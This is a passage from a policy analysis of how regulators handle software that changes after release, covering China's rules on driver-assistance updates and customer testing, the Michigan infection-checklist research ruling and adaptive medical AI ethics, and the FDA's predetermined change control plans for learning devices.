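In every case, the notice's technical annex requires carmakers to test driver assistance sufficiently before release, using simulation, closed tracks, public roads and cybersecurity tests, and to verify the functions and code of each update. Where no national standard covers a test, the carmaker may submit its own report. The carmaker must also tell the owner what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. The owner must confirm before the update goes ahead. This is weaker than consent to a test, because the required information does not include how well proven the software is.

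Under the notice, a car can be on sale and under test at the same time. In the early period of mass sales, carmakers must put new driver assistance through what the agencies call deep testing, under SAMR's supervision and normally for no more than 24 months. The carmaker submits a plan with the test items, the measurements it will monitor and the protections for consumers.

Carmakers must also report accidents that happen while driver assistance is in use. They have 48 hours, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed or the accident has a major social impact. Each quarter, they also report the number of cars with driver assistance and the hours and distance driven with it on. The US road safety agency lacked such mileage figures when it counted Tesla's crashes. Chinese carmakers send theirs to the regulators but not to the public.

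### What officials said in April

*Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) summarises MIIT's short public statement on the April 16 meeting, which told carmakers to test driver assistance rigorously, define its limits and inform consumers without exaggeration. The following Monday, the ministry added that the meeting had served to clarify the February rules on updates, according to Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. As reported, neither statement announced an end to tests on customers.

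That part comes from minutes that circulated online. They are probably genuine: two sources confirmed them to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025), and an attendee confirmed the transcript behind Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). But journalists described the restriction on testing in quite different ways:

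- Reuters reported that carmakers may no longer test and improve driver assistance through updates to delivered cars without approval.
- Ren, in *China to crack down on EV self-driving technology, ‘autonomous driving’ claims*, wrote that firms may not carry out mass testing without approval.
- Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, reported that carmakers should hold no test events with customers before a product is final. Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to test drives of this kind.
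- Li wrote that carmakers should not organise large public tests "for publicity purposes".

If Reuters and Ren are right, a carmaker could still run a customer beta with permission. Under Bloomberg's account it could not, and Li's might not cover a beta that the firm ran quietly for its engineers. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), from a European road safety group, has a stronger title than its text supports, since the text mentions only tests without regulatory approval.

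According to the leaked minutes, carmakers were also told to send fewer updates and to treat emergency updates as recalls or production halts. The second instruction roughly follows the notice. Although the minutes are not a published rule, a carmaker that needs MIIT's approval for its next model has good reason to follow them.

### How the rule works for a trial parking feature

Under the Chinese notice, an update triggers the carmaker's duties. The level of automation still determines which permit a carmaker needs, but a firm can't avoid the rules by calling its system Level 2. Uber's 2016 defence that a human was supervising would not have helped it under the notice. Regulators also don't need to work out whether a company hopes to remove the driver one day. A draft of Shanghai's road-testing rules similarly covers tests of both driver assistance and more automated cars.

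Suppose a carmaker has developed a feature that parks the car in narrow spaces and wants to send a trial version to 10,000 owners to see how well it works.

The carmaker first has to compare the feature with the model's approved parameters. Parking assistance is one of them, so an update that lets the cars park themselves for the first time almost certainly requires a change permit as well as a filing. If the cars could already park themselves and the update only makes the steering smoother, a filing may be enough.

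The firm then has to test the feature without the 10,000 owners. The annex requires a parking system to be able to detect other road users and obstacles in its operating area, and to stop or slow down to avoid hitting them. Since validation must come before release, the firm has to gather the evidence for this with its own staff and test cars.

If the engineers still regard the feature as a trial at this point, the April minutes require the firm to get approval, according to Reuters, or to wait until the product is final, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's source also said that officials no longer wanted cars to park themselves unless the driver was inside.

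After finishing the feature and getting any permit it needs, the carmaker could still send the update to 10,000 owners before everyone else, because neither the annex nor the agencies' explanation forbids a staged release. Each owner would have to confirm the update, and the carmaker would have to report any collision. The same people might therefore receive much the same software a few months later than planned, after paid testers had dealt with the early faults.

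### The arguments over the rule

Phate Zhang, who founded CnEVPost, told Ren that widespread tests on public roads are risky "because most drivers are still unaware of the basics of autonomous driving". Unlike a professional test driver, an owner who has seen the advertising may not expect the software to fail. A remote update can also spread a mistake to many cars. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that carmakers had notified SAMR of 4,047 updates by the end of 2024. These covered 486 million vehicles, or about 120,000 per update, counting a car again each time it was updated.

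The Xiaomi crash is a better argument for monitoring drivers and advertising honestly, which the notice also requires, than for ending beta tests. The reports don't describe the car's software as a trial version, and a driver can get only two seconds' warning from an approved product too.

Critics can object that test fleets are too small to find rare faults. If the parking feature must fail less than once in 50,000 attempts, the carmaker needs about 150,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets that limit. A system that failed exactly once in 50,000 attempts, on average, would complete that many without a failure only 5% of the time. Ten thousand owners who each use the feature twice a day would make 150,000 attempts in seven and a half days, while 20 test cars that each park 100 times a day would take 75 days.

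A ten-week delay seems acceptable for a parking feature, but motorway driving is harder to test before release. If a fault appears once in 100 million kilometres, 100 test cars covering 500 kilometres a day each would take five and a half years to drive that far. No carmaker will wait that long, so customers will be the first to encounter some faults under any rule. The notice lets sold cars supply evidence of such faults after validation, through deep testing and accident reports, but this helps only if regulators study it.

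Slower safety fixes are a more serious drawback. Bloomberg expected the new rules to delay some driver assistance systems by months, and analysts told Reuters that development would slow and costs would rise. The agencies reply that carmakers can release an urgent fix for a defect under the recall procedure. But the carmaker must then stop making and selling the affected cars, which gives it a reason to present the fix as a routine improvement. An update that makes a car safer without fixing what the law counts as a defect can't use the recall procedure, and it has to wait for a permit if it changes a parameter.

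It is also hard to say when software is finished if its maker retrains it every few weeks. The notice partly avoids the problem by requiring that a version be sufficiently tested and match its approved parameters, regardless of any planned changes. But "sufficiently" leaves carmakers a lot of discretion. A retrained network that changes none of the listed parameters needs only a filing, even if it drives quite differently from the old one.

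### Collecting data for later training

The notice does not appear to stop carmakers from recording customers' driving and using the recordings to train later versions of their systems. The annex requires carmakers to protect personal information and prevent unauthorised extraction of data, but it doesn't address collection for training. Regulators also depend on data from sold cars, since carmakers could hardly compile the quarterly reports without it. Other Chinese laws on data and mapping may limit what carmakers can record.

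It is less clear how the rules apply to shadow mode. Shadow mode doesn't expose anyone to the new network's driving mistakes, but the carmaker has to install that network on the customer's car, which is a software update. On a plain reading of the rules, the carmaker would at least have to file the update. Customers in China can therefore keep helping to train driver assistance, but the carmaker has to validate each new version before they drive with it.

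### Enforcement and the new national standards

The notice sets no penalties of its own, according to CMS, so general law applies. A carmaker that fails to file required information and ignores an order to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large firm. Refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation can bring a fine of up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, the loss of a licence. MIIT can also withhold permits, which is probably a greater threat than these penalties.

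In August 2025 the two agencies proposed a firmer notice that would forbid carmakers to send updates without filing them or to push insufficiently tested versions to users. SAMR would also run special checks on firms that update often. It is unclear whether the agencies adopted the draft, or how many carmakers they have punished for unfiled or untested updates. Tesla had already paused a limited trial of FSD in China several days before the Xiaomi crash, as ETSC noted, so neither the crash nor the April meeting can explain that decision.

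China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The article also reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that the April 2026 draft gave new models 13 months after the standard takes effect to comply, and already approved models 25 months. If the final text kept those periods, already approved models will not have to meet the standard until February 2029.

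The standard makes "sufficiently tested" more definite. Inspectors will check documents and run tests on tracks and public roads. The newspaper China Business Times reported in July 2026 that the standard includes some track tests, with set pass conditions, that the equivalent UN regulation lacks. People's Daily reported that the standard also requires owners to read the instructions and complete training before using the system, and to confirm from time to time that they still understand it.

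Two related standards start later. Automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory for light vehicles on January 1, 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. A standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on July 1, 2027, but it excludes automated parking, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. The Level 2 standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving, so the parking feature sent to 10,000 owners seems to fall outside both that standard and the one for Levels 3 and 4.

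## Treatment or research: the Michigan infection checklist and medical devices that learn

Regulators in California look at what a car can do, and regulators in China look at what an update changes. Medicine has an older approach that depends on the purpose of an intervention. A doctor who prescribes a drug to cure a patient is treating her. If he gives her the same drug at the same dose to find out how well it works, he is doing research and usually needs an ethics committee's approval and the patient's consent.

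The distinction between treatment and research is hard to apply when one activity has both purposes, as may be the case when a hospital uses software that learns from its patients. In 2007, US officials ruled on a simpler case, a checklist that intensive care staff in Michigan used to prevent infections.

### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to set ethical principles for research on people. The best-known scandal of the time was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld an effective treatment. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) opens by distinguishing practice from research, because the commission had to settle which activities needed review.

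The commission defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis or permits conclusions, and so contributes to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. A procedure isn't research just because it is new. A surgeon who improvises a new technique to save a patient during an operation is practising medicine, although the commission wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage.

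In *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) call this a "segregation model". The commission knew that research and practice often occur together, as when doctors evaluate a therapy while giving it. Its rule for such cases was that an activity with "any element of research" must be reviewed.

The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies, makes the distinction between treatment and research a legal one. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines research as "a systematic investigation", which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing a product on people is therefore research only if the tester aims to learn something general.

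The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule for that research. It usually does not cover a company that tests its own product with its own money, though the FDA has separate requirements for clinical trials of drugs and medical devices.

An institution bound by the rules must send its research plan to an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics committee. At least one member must come from outside the institution, and at least one must be a non-scientist. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the choice of subjects is fair. The researchers must then tell each subject that this is research, explain its purpose, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and say that refusing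 carries no penalty.

The board can waive consent if the research adds no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. If the study uses identifiable data, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably use anonymous data instead. They have to inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate.

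The rule also defines "subject" narrowly. A researcher must intervene or interact with a living person, or use private information that readily identifies the person. Research on data without identifiers remains outside the rule (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### The Michigan checklist

Intensive care doctors often place a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cited estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in US intensive care units, causing up to 28,000 deaths. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with Michigan's hospital association on a programme to reduce these infections.

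The staff had to follow five steps that federal health authorities already recommended: washing their hands, using full-barrier precautions, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. They had a checklist to make sure that they followed every step. If a doctor skipped one, a colleague could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency.

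Of the 108 intensive care units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month follow-up. The mean rate, which is more sensitive to units with high rates, fell from 7.7 to 1.4.

The study compared units with themselves before and after the programme. All the teams wanted to take part and choose their own starting date, so the researchers couldn't randomly assign some to wait. This made it harder to show that the programme caused the fall in infections, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before they started. But according to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of a programme modelled on this one, later studies with comparison groups suggest that the effect was probably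 real. In a randomised trial elsewhere, infections in hospitals using the programme fell faster than the general downward trend.

### Two federal rulings on the same procedures

Johns Hopkins had sent the project to its ethics board in September 2003. The board exempted it from full review under a provision for studies of existing records. After the paper came out, someone complained in writing to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, that the researchers had obtained neither proper review nor consent.

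Johns Hopkins replied that its own part was exempt research and that the hospitals' part was quality improvement, the routine work of making care better. In July, OHRP (2007) rejected both claims. It found that the exemption did not apply because the hospitals collected the infection records after the board had granted it. A quality improvement project can also be research, and OHRP found that this one was, with both the patients and the staff as its subjects.

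Most of OHRP's evidence came from the researchers' paperwork. The application to the ethics board listed hypotheses and the aim of evaluating the programme's effects. The federal grant application had "Yes" ticked for research on human subjects. The published paper called the procedures a "study intervention", and its main hypothesis was that infections would fall within three months.

OHRP (2007) recorded in November that Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project and that he had confirmed work with the data had stopped. According to OHRP's letter to the hospital association (2007), the association advised hospitals to suspend everything connected with the project until an ethics board approved it. The rule meant to protect patients had interrupted a programme that appeared to be preventing infections.

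In February, OHRP (2008) closed the case and let the programme continue without ethics review. The office did not withdraw its finding about the original study, although the decision looked like a reversal. It reasoned that the project had changed. Federal funding for the first phase had ended in 2005, the hospitals now used the checklist because it worked, and Johns Hopkins received only de-identified data that the hospitals collected for their own purposes.

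Pronovost then asked how the rule would apply if hospitals in other states adopted the programme while Johns Hopkins studied the results. In July, OHRP replied in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that a programme is separable from the research unless a hospital implements it "for a research purpose", or alters or controls it to answer a research question. If the programme is separable, the rule can apply only to the collection and analysis of data.

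| | Michigan, 2004–05 | Michigan, early 2008 | Other states, planned in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures on the ward | The five procedures | The same | The same |
| Why hospitals used them | To improve care and to find out how well the programme worked | To improve care | To improve care |
| What Johns Hopkins received | Infection data and staff surveys | Data without identifiers | Infection totals and anonymous staff surveys |
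| OHRP's view of the programme | Research on human subjects | Clinical care | Quality improvement |
| Ethics review required? | Yes | No | No |

### Purpose, publication and measurement

Whether the hospitals were doing research depended on their purpose. HHS advises that an intention to publish is an "insufficient criterion" for deciding whether quality improvement is research, because people also publish accounts of non-research work. A project can also be research if nobody intends to publish it. The Michigan paper counted against Johns Hopkins only as evidence of what the researchers had set out to do. By the same logic, keeping the results secret doesn't stop a company's work from being research.

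Pronovost objected that OHRP was sending hospitals the message that they should improve care without analysing whether the improvements work. Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* reported this criticism while his follow-up study was on hold. He had a point, since a hospital that introduced the same checklist and never counted infections would have faced no federal complaint.

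OHRP's later guidance answers part of this objection by allowing hospitals to measure the results of a proven practice for their own purposes without ethics review. But the practice in Michigan was federally recommended before the study, and it still became research when the hospitals adopted it partly to see how far infections would fall. A rule based on purpose will always protect some patients as research subjects but not others who get identical treatment.

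Those protections would also probably have had a limited effect in Michigan. OHRP wrote in its closing letter that the original study would likely have qualified for a waiver of consent and for expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members can approve a low-risk study without a full meeting. If Johns Hopkins had followed the rule from the start, the patients would probably still not have known about the study, but someone independent would have read the plan. Ivor Pritchard, then OHRP's acting director, said in OHRP's announcement (2008) that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity". American Medical News (2008) described a new willingness to reconsider whether rules for high-risk experiments should cover this kind of work.

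### Sparrow and colleagues' argument about learning devices

Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads chest X-rays. The program flags a probable tumour on a patient's scan, and his doctor orders a biopsy, which shows whether the program was right. The scan and the biopsy result then go to the program's maker, which uses them to train it further, so the patient who came for a diagnosis has also supplied a training example.

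Robert Sparrow, Joshua Hatherley, Justin Oakley and Chris Bain, all at Monash University in Australia, argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (2024) that the patient is a research subject. They call their case prima facie, meaning it holds unless someone gives a good enough reason against it. They rely on the Belmont definitions and several separate considerations.

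They begin with how the maker built the program. Other scholars already count collecting patients' data to train a medical model as research. Training the same model on more patients' data after release is essentially the same process, so it should count as research too. It may be impossible to say what hypothesis is tested by training a large neural network, but if the training works, the program gets better at recognising tumours in new patients. That improvement fits the definition of generalisable knowledge reasonably well, even though the knowledge is stored in parameters that nobody can read.

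Training on the patient's case can help only other people, unless he comes back for another scan. In most cases, a locked copy of the same program would have given him the same reading, and he already has his diagnosis by the time his biopsy result enters the training data. The paper concludes that the purpose of the training is to produce knowledge, not to treat him.

The patient benefits because the program improved by training on earlier patients, and that may be a good reason for him to contribute in turn. But this benefit doesn't make the use of his own data part of his treatment, just as a man who received donated blood last year isn't being treated when he gives blood today.

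Sparrow and colleagues also point out that each additional patient improves the product, so the maker gains if doctors use it on people who don't need it. This incentive is strongest for patients with rare conditions, because their data are especially useful. The maker may also want to exclude patients who would benefit from the product but whose data would make its training worse.

This incentive is a good reason for someone independent to watch the maker, but a weaker reason to call the activity research. Drug companies also gain when doctors prescribe their products unnecessarily, and nobody concludes that every prescription is a study. The incentive supports the paper's conclusion only when combined with the point that the patient gets nothing from the training.

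Finally, they argue that learning can add risk. A program can pick up a false association from new data. Even if it only gets better, a doctor who learned its earlier weaknesses may now trust it too little or too much. They also suggest, while admitting that this is somewhat speculative, that the hospital may ask patients for extra tests or visits to supply the correct answers for training.

The paper is about adaptive systems, but most of its reasoning doesn't depend on how often the model changes. If a maker locks each version for a year while collecting scans to train the next, patients still gain nothing from contributing, and the maker still wants more patients. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to explain why the makers of many locked devices aren't doing research too.

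### Devices that learn about one patient

Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only to serve the person using it. Their examples include implants that predict epileptic seizures or dangerous heart rhythms, which could adjust to their owner's body over the years. The training then has the same purpose as the treatment, so using the implant is clinical practice, or perhaps quality improvement.

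The exception no longer applies if the maker also uses the results to improve other people's devices. This includes federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The recordings never leave the implant, which helps protect privacy, but the owner is now contributing to other people's treatment.

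Under the Belmont definitions, switching on a data connection can turn a patient into a research subject even though the implant goes on doing the same thing for her. Practice must aim "solely" at the patient's well-being, and any element of research triggers review. The alternative is to separate the two, as OHRP did in 2008, and count the implant as treatment and only the shared training as research.

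Shared learning can also make some patients' treatment worse. Suppose a program treats 900 patients from one population and 100 from another, and makes errors in 10% of cases in each group. An update lowers the error rate to 8% in the larger group but raises it to 20% in the smaller one. Total errors drop from 100 to 92, so the update looks like an improvement, even though errors in the smaller group double from 10 to 20.

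Sparrow and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify asking people in the smaller group to accept the burdens of research that is likely to harm people like them. They infer that research ethics would severely limit shared learning. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because a maker can measure errors separately in each group before releasing an update and hold back one that harms a group. The problem is still serious if a device updates itself without such a check, or if the group is too small for anyone to measure its error rate.

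### Objections, and what each would defeat

The most direct objection is that retraining a medical program is quality improvement. *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), guidance for staff at the US National Institutes of Health, describes quality improvement as work to improve a process in a local setting, judged against accepted standards. If a hospital adjusts the X-ray program to its own scanners and patients, that work could fit this description. In that case the objection succeeds, because the premise that the learning aims at generalisable knowledge is false. The objection fails if the maker sends the retrained program to 200 other hospitals, because the purpose then extends well beyond the place where the data came from.

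Sparrow and colleagues concede that the quality improvement view is more plausible for a program trained for one site. They still resist it, because learning carries risk and changes the relationship between patients and clinicians. Their argument is weaker here, because Belmont and the Common Rule both define research by its purpose. Risk and conflicts of interest are reasons for oversight, but they don't turn treatment into research.

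The authors also consider a comparison with surgical innovation, which many people place between research and practice. A surgeon who tries a new technique hopes it will work better for this patient than the standard operation. Training on the patient's data offers the patient no similar hope of benefit, so the comparison doesn't weaken the authors' argument.

The premises about purpose don't depend on the size of the risk, so others can't refute them by saying the risk is too small to matter. Under the Common Rule, low risk can justify a quicker review and possibly a waiver of consent, but it doesn't justify calling something treatment. An ethics board would also have to separate the risk of the research from the risks of care the patient would receive anyway. For the X-ray program, that means comparing the learning version with a locked one. The difference in risk might be very small if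 the maker validates each update, but very large if nobody does.

Supporters of a "learning healthcare system", who think routine care should itself generate knowledge, make a more fundamental objection. In 2013, Ruth Faden and her colleagues proposed that the need for independent ethical oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, regardless of whether it is called research or practice. On this view, Sparrow and colleagues could be wrong to conclude that patients need the protections of research subjects, even if all their premises are true.

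The Michigan case gives this view some support. OHRP's classification changed between 2005 and 2008 although the procedures on the ward did not, so the classification was a poor guide to how much protection patients needed. Sparrow and colleagues reply that some learning activities need research-style rules, particularly if they burden patients, and that ignoring the distinction between treatment and research makes it easier to exploit people. Their reply is most convincing for commercial products. When a hospital studies its own care, the people who weigh the risks are also responsible for the patients. A company that trains a program on patients in many hospitals has no such responsibility to any one patient, so somebody else would have to weigh the risks.

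The remaining objection is that ethics review and consent are too burdensome. After the 2007 ruling, a doctor told the medical journalist Linda Carroll that a trainee with six months for a project might spend one of them on ethics review and then need consent from everyone involved. He predicted that the ruling would "shut down innovation". Sparrow and colleagues accept that requiring consent could make some diagnostic systems impractical, since doctors often use such systems without a formal consent procedure.

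The burden of review may justify lighter rules, but it doesn't show that an activity isn't research. The Common Rule already allows lighter requirements through waivers, and Sparrow and colleagues would let ethics boards decide case by case whether to accept spoken consent or treat consent to the device as covering the training. Review has also become less burdensome since the Michigan case. In 2007 the hospital association wanted approval from every ethics board concerned, but since January 2020 US institutions that collaborate on a covered study have generally had to rely on a single board.

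Researchers must get a board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. If each weekly update of the X-ray program counted as a change to the study, the board would have to approve 52 changes a year. It would be more sensible for the board to approve the update method and its limits once, much as the FDA can accept a plan for future changes.

### Applying OHRP's criterion to a learning device

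US law might not treat the X-ray patient as a research subject even if the training is research. The hospital uses the program to diagnose him, and the program would have read his scan the same way if nobody had planned to train on it. If the hospital removes his name and other identifiers before it sends the data, and the maker can't readily tell who he is, the case resembles Michigan in 2008, because the diagnosis can be separated from the research and the research has no human subjects in the legal sense.

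Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may be able to learn from data without identifiers and that others may not. This limits what their argument can establish about US law, but the ethical argument still holds. Even if the hospital removes a patient's identifiers from the data, he gains nothing from the training, and his doctor may still trust the program too much after an update.

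The answer changes when the learning affects the patient's care. If the hospital orders a second scan only to supply a label for training, it has altered that care for a research purpose. Each exploratory recommendation from a system that learns by trial and error also alters care for that purpose. If the maker randomly gives some hospitals the new version and others the old one to see which works better, the comparison is research under the NIH guidance. The Common Rule still applies only if the research has federal funding or another link to the rule.

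An untested update is harder to classify. The Belmont commission wrote that a procedure doesn't become research merely by being new or untested. But HHS advises that a project may be research if it introduces an untested intervention both to improve care and to gather evidence of how well it works. NIH is stricter and classifies a project as research if neither evidence nor professional consensus supports its interventions. If a program updates itself overnight and treats patients in the morning while its maker monitors their results to see whether the update worked, it could easily fit both agencies' descriptions of research.

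### The UK's call for clarity

British officials have acknowledged the same uncertainty. On September 10, 2026, a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare published its recommendations. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees the ethics review of health research in England, said in a statement the same day that it had advised the commission of the need for "greater clarity about when AI-related activities constitute research" and about which rules then apply.

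Matt Westmore, the HRA's chief executive, described the boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care as "increasingly blurred". The HRA promised clearer guidance under a new two-year plan meant to help researchers and developers understand when the rules for research apply, but it did not offer a criterion for drawing the boundaries. It also said it would work with the UK's medicines and devices regulator on how their approval routes fit together.

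## Medical software approved together with its future changes

If makers keep retraining their medical software, the FDA can't review every version at length, just as an ethics board couldn't for 52 updates a year. So the FDA reviews future changes along with the device. The maker describes how it will retrain the software and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those versions without asking again.

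### Testing first, then sale

In the United States, a company usually tests an unapproved device on patients under an investigational device exemption, which lets it supply the device for a study before the device can be sold commercially. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study. For other devices, the board's approval is usually enough. Patients must normally give informed consent. The company may not promote the device as safe or effective, and it may charge no more than it needs to recover its costs.

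During the study, the company may make small design changes to the device in response to what it learns, but must tell the FDA within five working days. It needs approval for significant changes. These rules suit a device that is still developing.

The rules for selling a device are less flexible. For the riskiest devices, the company must apply for premarket approval and show that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need review go through 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

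After a 510(k) clearance, the company needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. After a premarket approval, the threshold is lower, and most changes that affect safety or effectiveness require a new submission. The company is the first to judge whether a change needs one, and if it decides the change is too small, it records the change in its own files.

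A learning device fits badly into this system because retraining is meant to change how the software performs. If the change is significant, the company has to go back to the FDA, which aims to decide most 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its software every week would produce a dozen newer versions in that time.

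The company could lock the software, but doctors would then keep using a version the company knows how to improve. Keeping the device in a study forever wouldn't work either, because the company would need each patient's consent and couldn't make a profit, and the rules forbid prolonging a study unduly.

### What a change plan contains

The FDA calls its alternative a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans their own legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA explained what it expects from them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition dates from August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarised it for manufacturers that month. The guidance isn't binding, but under the statute a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised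 plan. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for industry, FDA official Jessica Paulsen stressed that plans are optional.

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the changes the maker intends to make. The FDA wants this list to be short, with specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining on new data, compatibility with another model of scanner, and use in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. For example, the maker of a program that analyses skin lesions could plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker would need a new submission to use a thermal camera or to offer the program directly to patients.

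The modification protocol covers how the maker will carry out each change. It has four parts:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, who will decide the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people training the model.
- Retraining practices include which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
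- Performance evaluation sets the tests, the statistics and the results that a new version must achieve. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record this and not release the change.
- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the maker will monitor it afterwards.

The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents small declines from adding up. Suppose a program detects 90% of cases and the plan allows a new version to be up to three percentage points worse. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could bring detection down to 75%. Comparing each version with the original as well keeps the minimum at 87%.

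The last component is the impact assessment, in which the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. Two updates that are harmless separately could be harmful together, for instance if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other admits data from a noisier sensor.

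The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with the device and with every change the plan lists. If it can't agree with the maker about the plan, it may authorise the device without one. If the maker departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

Congress also limited the use of unreviewed changes in later 510(k) submissions. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, which excludes changes made under the plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in another submission.

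### Automatic changes, local changes and labels

The FDA's definition of a plan is broad enough to cover a device that updates itself. The maker must state whether people or software will make each change, and how often. The FDA says it "will consider" automatic changes, and that whether they are acceptable depends on the device's benefits and risks, the change itself and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that makers limit how far an automatic update can go. MiRa Jacobs, another official at the FDA webinar, urged makers to discuss automatic or local changes with the agency before they apply.

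A local change makes copies of the same device differ between hospitals or patients, so the maker must also explain which local conditions justify the difference. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains it at particular hospitals for patients with a condition it had too little data on before, and checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes. If the maker follows the protocol, it can release the change, but only at those hospitals. If the maker has to use a different method to establish the correct answers, it needs a new submission, even though the change was on the list.

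A plan for local changes requires much more testing than a plan for one shared model. If 200 hospitals each have their own version and each version is updated four times a year, the maker has 800 versions to validate every year. Some hospitals will also have too few patients to provide a useful test set.

The FDA asks makers to state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will be told about changes. If a device is changed for a particular site, the label should also cover that site's version. The FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the results required, although makers can leave out trade secrets.

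These disclosures are mainly for the device's users, who are usually the staff in a hospital. A patient in a study of an unapproved device normally has to agree to take part, but a patient whose hospital installs an update under a plan may never hear of it. The FDA treats the update as part of an authorised product, so the first patients it is used on aren't test participants under the device rules. Those rules don't settle whether the patients are research subjects in the ethical sense.

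### An intensive care monitor

In a hypothetical example from the FDA, an intensive care monitor reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A model sounds an alarm if it detects patterns that occur when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

The FDA leaves the thresholds as letters, so all the figures below are illustrative.

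| Measure | Original version | Retrained version | Condition in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of instability detected | 90% | 89.5% | Confidence interval for the change stays above a loss of 3 percentage points |
| False alarms per patient per day | 6 | 4 | Statistically significant reduction |

The confidence interval matters because a worse version can look acceptable in a test by luck. Suppose the maker tries both versions on 2,000 episodes that it kept out of training, and the retrained version's detection rate is 0.5 percentage points lower. A simple 95% confidence interval, which treats the two results as independent, runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The whole interval is above the limit of −3, so the version passes. With only 500 episodes and the same detection rates, the interval would extend to a loss of 4.3 points and the version would fail, which gives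 the maker a reason to collect a large test set.

If the reduction in false alarms is also statistically significant, the plan covers the change. The maker updates the label, informs the hospitals, records the change in its own files and releases the new version without submitting it to the FDA for approval.

In a 20-bed unit, the update would reduce false alarms from 120 a day to 80. That could help staff respond to real alarms, since people who hear constant false alarms tend to react more slowly. But the monitor would also miss about five more emergencies in every 1,000, and the plan would allow up to 30. By accepting the plan, the FDA agrees to this trade-off before anyone knows exactly what the retrained model will do.

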